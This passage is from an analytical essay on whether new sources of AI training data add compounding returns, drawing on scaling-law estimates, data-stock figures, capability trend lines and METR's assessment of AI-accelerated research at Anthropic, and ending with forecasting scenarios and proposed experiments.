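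Their experiments could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. An earlier estimate based on released models was 22,000-fold, which leaves a gap of about 3.2-fold. Some readers concluded that data could have contributed at most 3.2-fold over those 11 years, compared with 12.0-fold over six years in the crossed experiment. Fogelson, a co-author, replied that the team doesn't claim that data must fill the gap or that its results explain improvements in capability more broadly.

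The disagreement probably comes from how capability was measured. Gundlach's team measured how well models predict ordinary text, and data chosen to teach mathematics or question-answering may barely improve that. The crossed experiment used benchmarks, where such data raises scores directly. Data therefore accounts for a large share of progress in test scores and a much smaller share of progress in text prediction.

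Other estimates have the same problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates that the required resources halve every six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things. Two concern the resources needed to train a model. The third concerns the resources needed to run one, and the essay attributes most of that improvement to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

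Algorithms can improve quickly even when the data can't. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. That is much faster than the 1.24-fold a year in the crossed experiment, partly because the speedrun measures time on particular chips, so better use of those chips also counts. Some savings found in a public contest over one tiny task may also not carry over to larger models.

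In *The sample efficiency black hole*, a version of his essay on how much data models need, Patel argues indirectly that data drives progress. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and a competitor can copy the effects of good data, but not training tricks, by training on a public model's answers (distillation). The short lag could also occur if training tricks drove progress, because methods spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. Epoch AI's review likewise notes that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese developers have kept up.

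### Did each breakthrough add more than the last?

Even if data explains most of the progress, each new source might have added the same amount as the one before. The four breakthroughs in Freethink's history of AI brought in ImageNet in 2012, the web after 2017, human feedback in 2022 and verifiers in 2024. With so few events, whether new sources are arriving faster depends on what we count as a breakthrough. The intervals are five, five and two years, which suggests they are, but without human feedback the intervals are five and seven years.

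Only some of the sources on the list were combined with earlier ones. Developers applied human feedback and verifiers to models that had already trained on the web. But the first large language models trained on text and didn't use ImageNet, so the web's value can't have come from combining it with ImageNet.

Verifiers in particular would be almost useless without web text, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. A model that got each step of a 20-step task right half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts. According to Epoch AI's review, human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have achieved little in models the size of GPT-2, but probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

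This is the clearest example of a later source depending on an earlier one, and the gain from combining them was large. But it is only one pair, and showing that returns compound would require the next source after verifiers to add even more. Nobody knows yet what that source is.

### How much data is left

Human text, the oldest source of training data, is limited. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. That still seems to be the standard estimate.

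Assume a data exponent of 0.28 and a developer that has already trained on 100 trillion tokens. Using the rest of a 300-trillion-token stock would cut the data term of the scaling law by 26%. With a 1,000-trillion-token stock, the cut would be 48%. The remaining text would therefore help, but it can't sustain progress for long.

Freethink suggests video as the next source of training data, citing a figure of 500 hours uploaded to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. Even with nonstop speech at 150 words a minute, a year of uploads would contain about 2.4 trillion words, less than 1% of the estimated stock of text. Most of what video could add would have to come from pictures and sounds, which tend to compete with text for a model's capacity.

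Patel says that companies selling expert data to AI developers earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. Epoch AI's review reports that one of them, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data-related costs, including reinforcement learning environments. No firmer total for 2026 seems to be public.

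These sums are large, but computation costs much more. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic alone had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One sceptical estimate is that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on examples made by human experts at about $100 million a year.

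The gap in spending is some evidence against strongly rising returns to expert data, since a developer that expected each new source to help more than the last should shift its budget towards data. It isn't conclusive, because there may not be enough experts to hire, or companies may be slow to notice rising returns. The cost of data that developers generate with their own chips also appears in their accounts as computing.

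### Why the trend lines can't settle it

Two widely watched measures suggest that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which it attributes to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 forum post, the length of tasks AI models can complete was growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024.

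This acceleration is what compounding would look like, because it began when developers started to use verifiers at scale. But the post's author expects it to fade, because it comes from a one-time shift of computation to reinforcement learning rather than from rising returns to data. Suppose that a company's total computation triples every year, and that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 10-fold a year. After three years reinforcement learning takes 37% of the total, and in the fourth year it would need more than the whole budget. From then on it can grow only as fast as the total.

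In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction loss (which it calls log-perplexity) of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code, before post-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

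OpenAI attributes the 2026 fall in loss mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, with a smaller contribution from automation, and doesn't mention new data sources. The fall therefore may not contradict the scaling law, in which each equal increase in data lowers the loss by less. Models had also changed a lot before then while the loss barely moved. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The 2026 fall might therefore reflect OpenAI's return to pre-training after a period of neglect.

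The measurement might also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the measured loss rises even if the model is no worse. That would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was.

Nobody knows the floor on loss either, and the significance of any fall in loss depends on it. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and the model that began to produce important mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76. That fall is equivalent to training on about 5 times as much data of the same kind if the floor is 0.5, and about 88 times as much if it is 0.7, assuming that all the reducible loss shrinks with an exponent of 0.28. OpenAI also says that near the floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond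 to larger gains in capability.

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to find out why its AI progress had accelerated. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

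This result rules out one confounder but leaves the question about data open. AI assistants could have sped up progress by improving algorithms, or by improving the data through better training tasks and text filtering. Outsiders can't tell which. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computation or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

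METR also warns that its index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Even if the 1.9-fold figure is right, returns to spending could be falling. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year. A company that spends four times as much and progresses 1.9 times as fast gets about half as much progress per dollar.

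A trend line alone cannot show whether returns to additional training data compound. Suppose a capability index rises by 10, 12, 14 and 16 points in successive years. In each cell of the table, the first number is the gain from that year's new data source, and the second is the combined gain from computation, algorithms and labour.

| Year | Total gain | If returns to data diminish | If they are constant | If they increase |
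|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 + 2 | 5 + 5 | 3 + 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 + 5 | 5 + 7 | 5 + 7 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 + 8 | 5 + 9 | 7 + 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 + 11 | 5 + 11 | 9 + 7 |

All three explanations fit the index. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know how much the other inputs contributed, and companies rarely publish that. Even a sudden jump doesn't help much. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the strong results of Anthropic's Mythos model may reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that the company can't repeat every time.

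### What a forecaster should assume

The three patterns give similar short-term forecasts but very different long-term ones. Suppose the latest data source added 10 points, developers add one source a year, and everything else adds a steady 10 points a year. The table shows the total gain if each new source adds 20% less than the last, the same amount, or 20% more.

| Years ahead | 20% less each time | Same each time | 20% more each time |
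|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 34 | 40 | 46 |
| 5 | 77 | 100 | 139 |
| 10 | 136 | 200 | 412 |

After one year the forecasts differ by at most 4 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch AI's index. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. So a forecaster who checked after a year couldn't tell which pattern was right, even with perfect knowledge of the other inputs.

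Under diminishing returns, future sources would add at most 40 points in total in this example, however many there were. The forecast would then depend almost entirely on chips, algorithms and the number of researchers, and progress would slow if developers could no longer afford to expand their computing. Under constant returns, the forecast would depend mainly on how many distinct sources remain and what each will cost. Under increasing returns, a shortage of chips would matter less each year, and a developer with more sources than its rivals would pull further ahead, unless the rivals could copy its results by distillation.

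Even a small chance of compounding matters over ten years. If diminishing and constant returns each have a 50% chance, the average ten-year forecast is a gain of 168 points. Giving increasing returns a 10% chance raises it to 192. Over two years, the same change adds only about one point. It therefore makes sense to give compounding some weight in long-range forecasts, even without good evidence for it.

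The cheapest way to get better evidence would be to repeat the crossed experiment, varying data sources instead of recipes. Researchers could take eight sources, such as web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and add equal amounts of each, one source at a time, in the order that developers historically used them. Each model size would require nine models, including an untrained one as the starting point. Researchers would measure each gain in doublings of compute efficiency, on benchmarks that cover every source, and repeat the series at several sizes to see whether interference fades as models grow. If returns compound, the gains should rise along the series. If the gains fell, adding the sources in reverse order would help show whether the later ones were simply weaker.

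Companies could learn more from their own records. For each major model, they know how many tokens of each kind they added, how much they paid for them, and usually how the model performed without them, because they test this before a large training run. A table of the gains from those tokens for five or six successive models, with the computing budget held fixed, would be better evidence than any public trend. The three patterns would also be easier to tell apart if a developer's training computation stopped growing for a year while it kept adding new sources, because its progress that year would come only from data and better methods.
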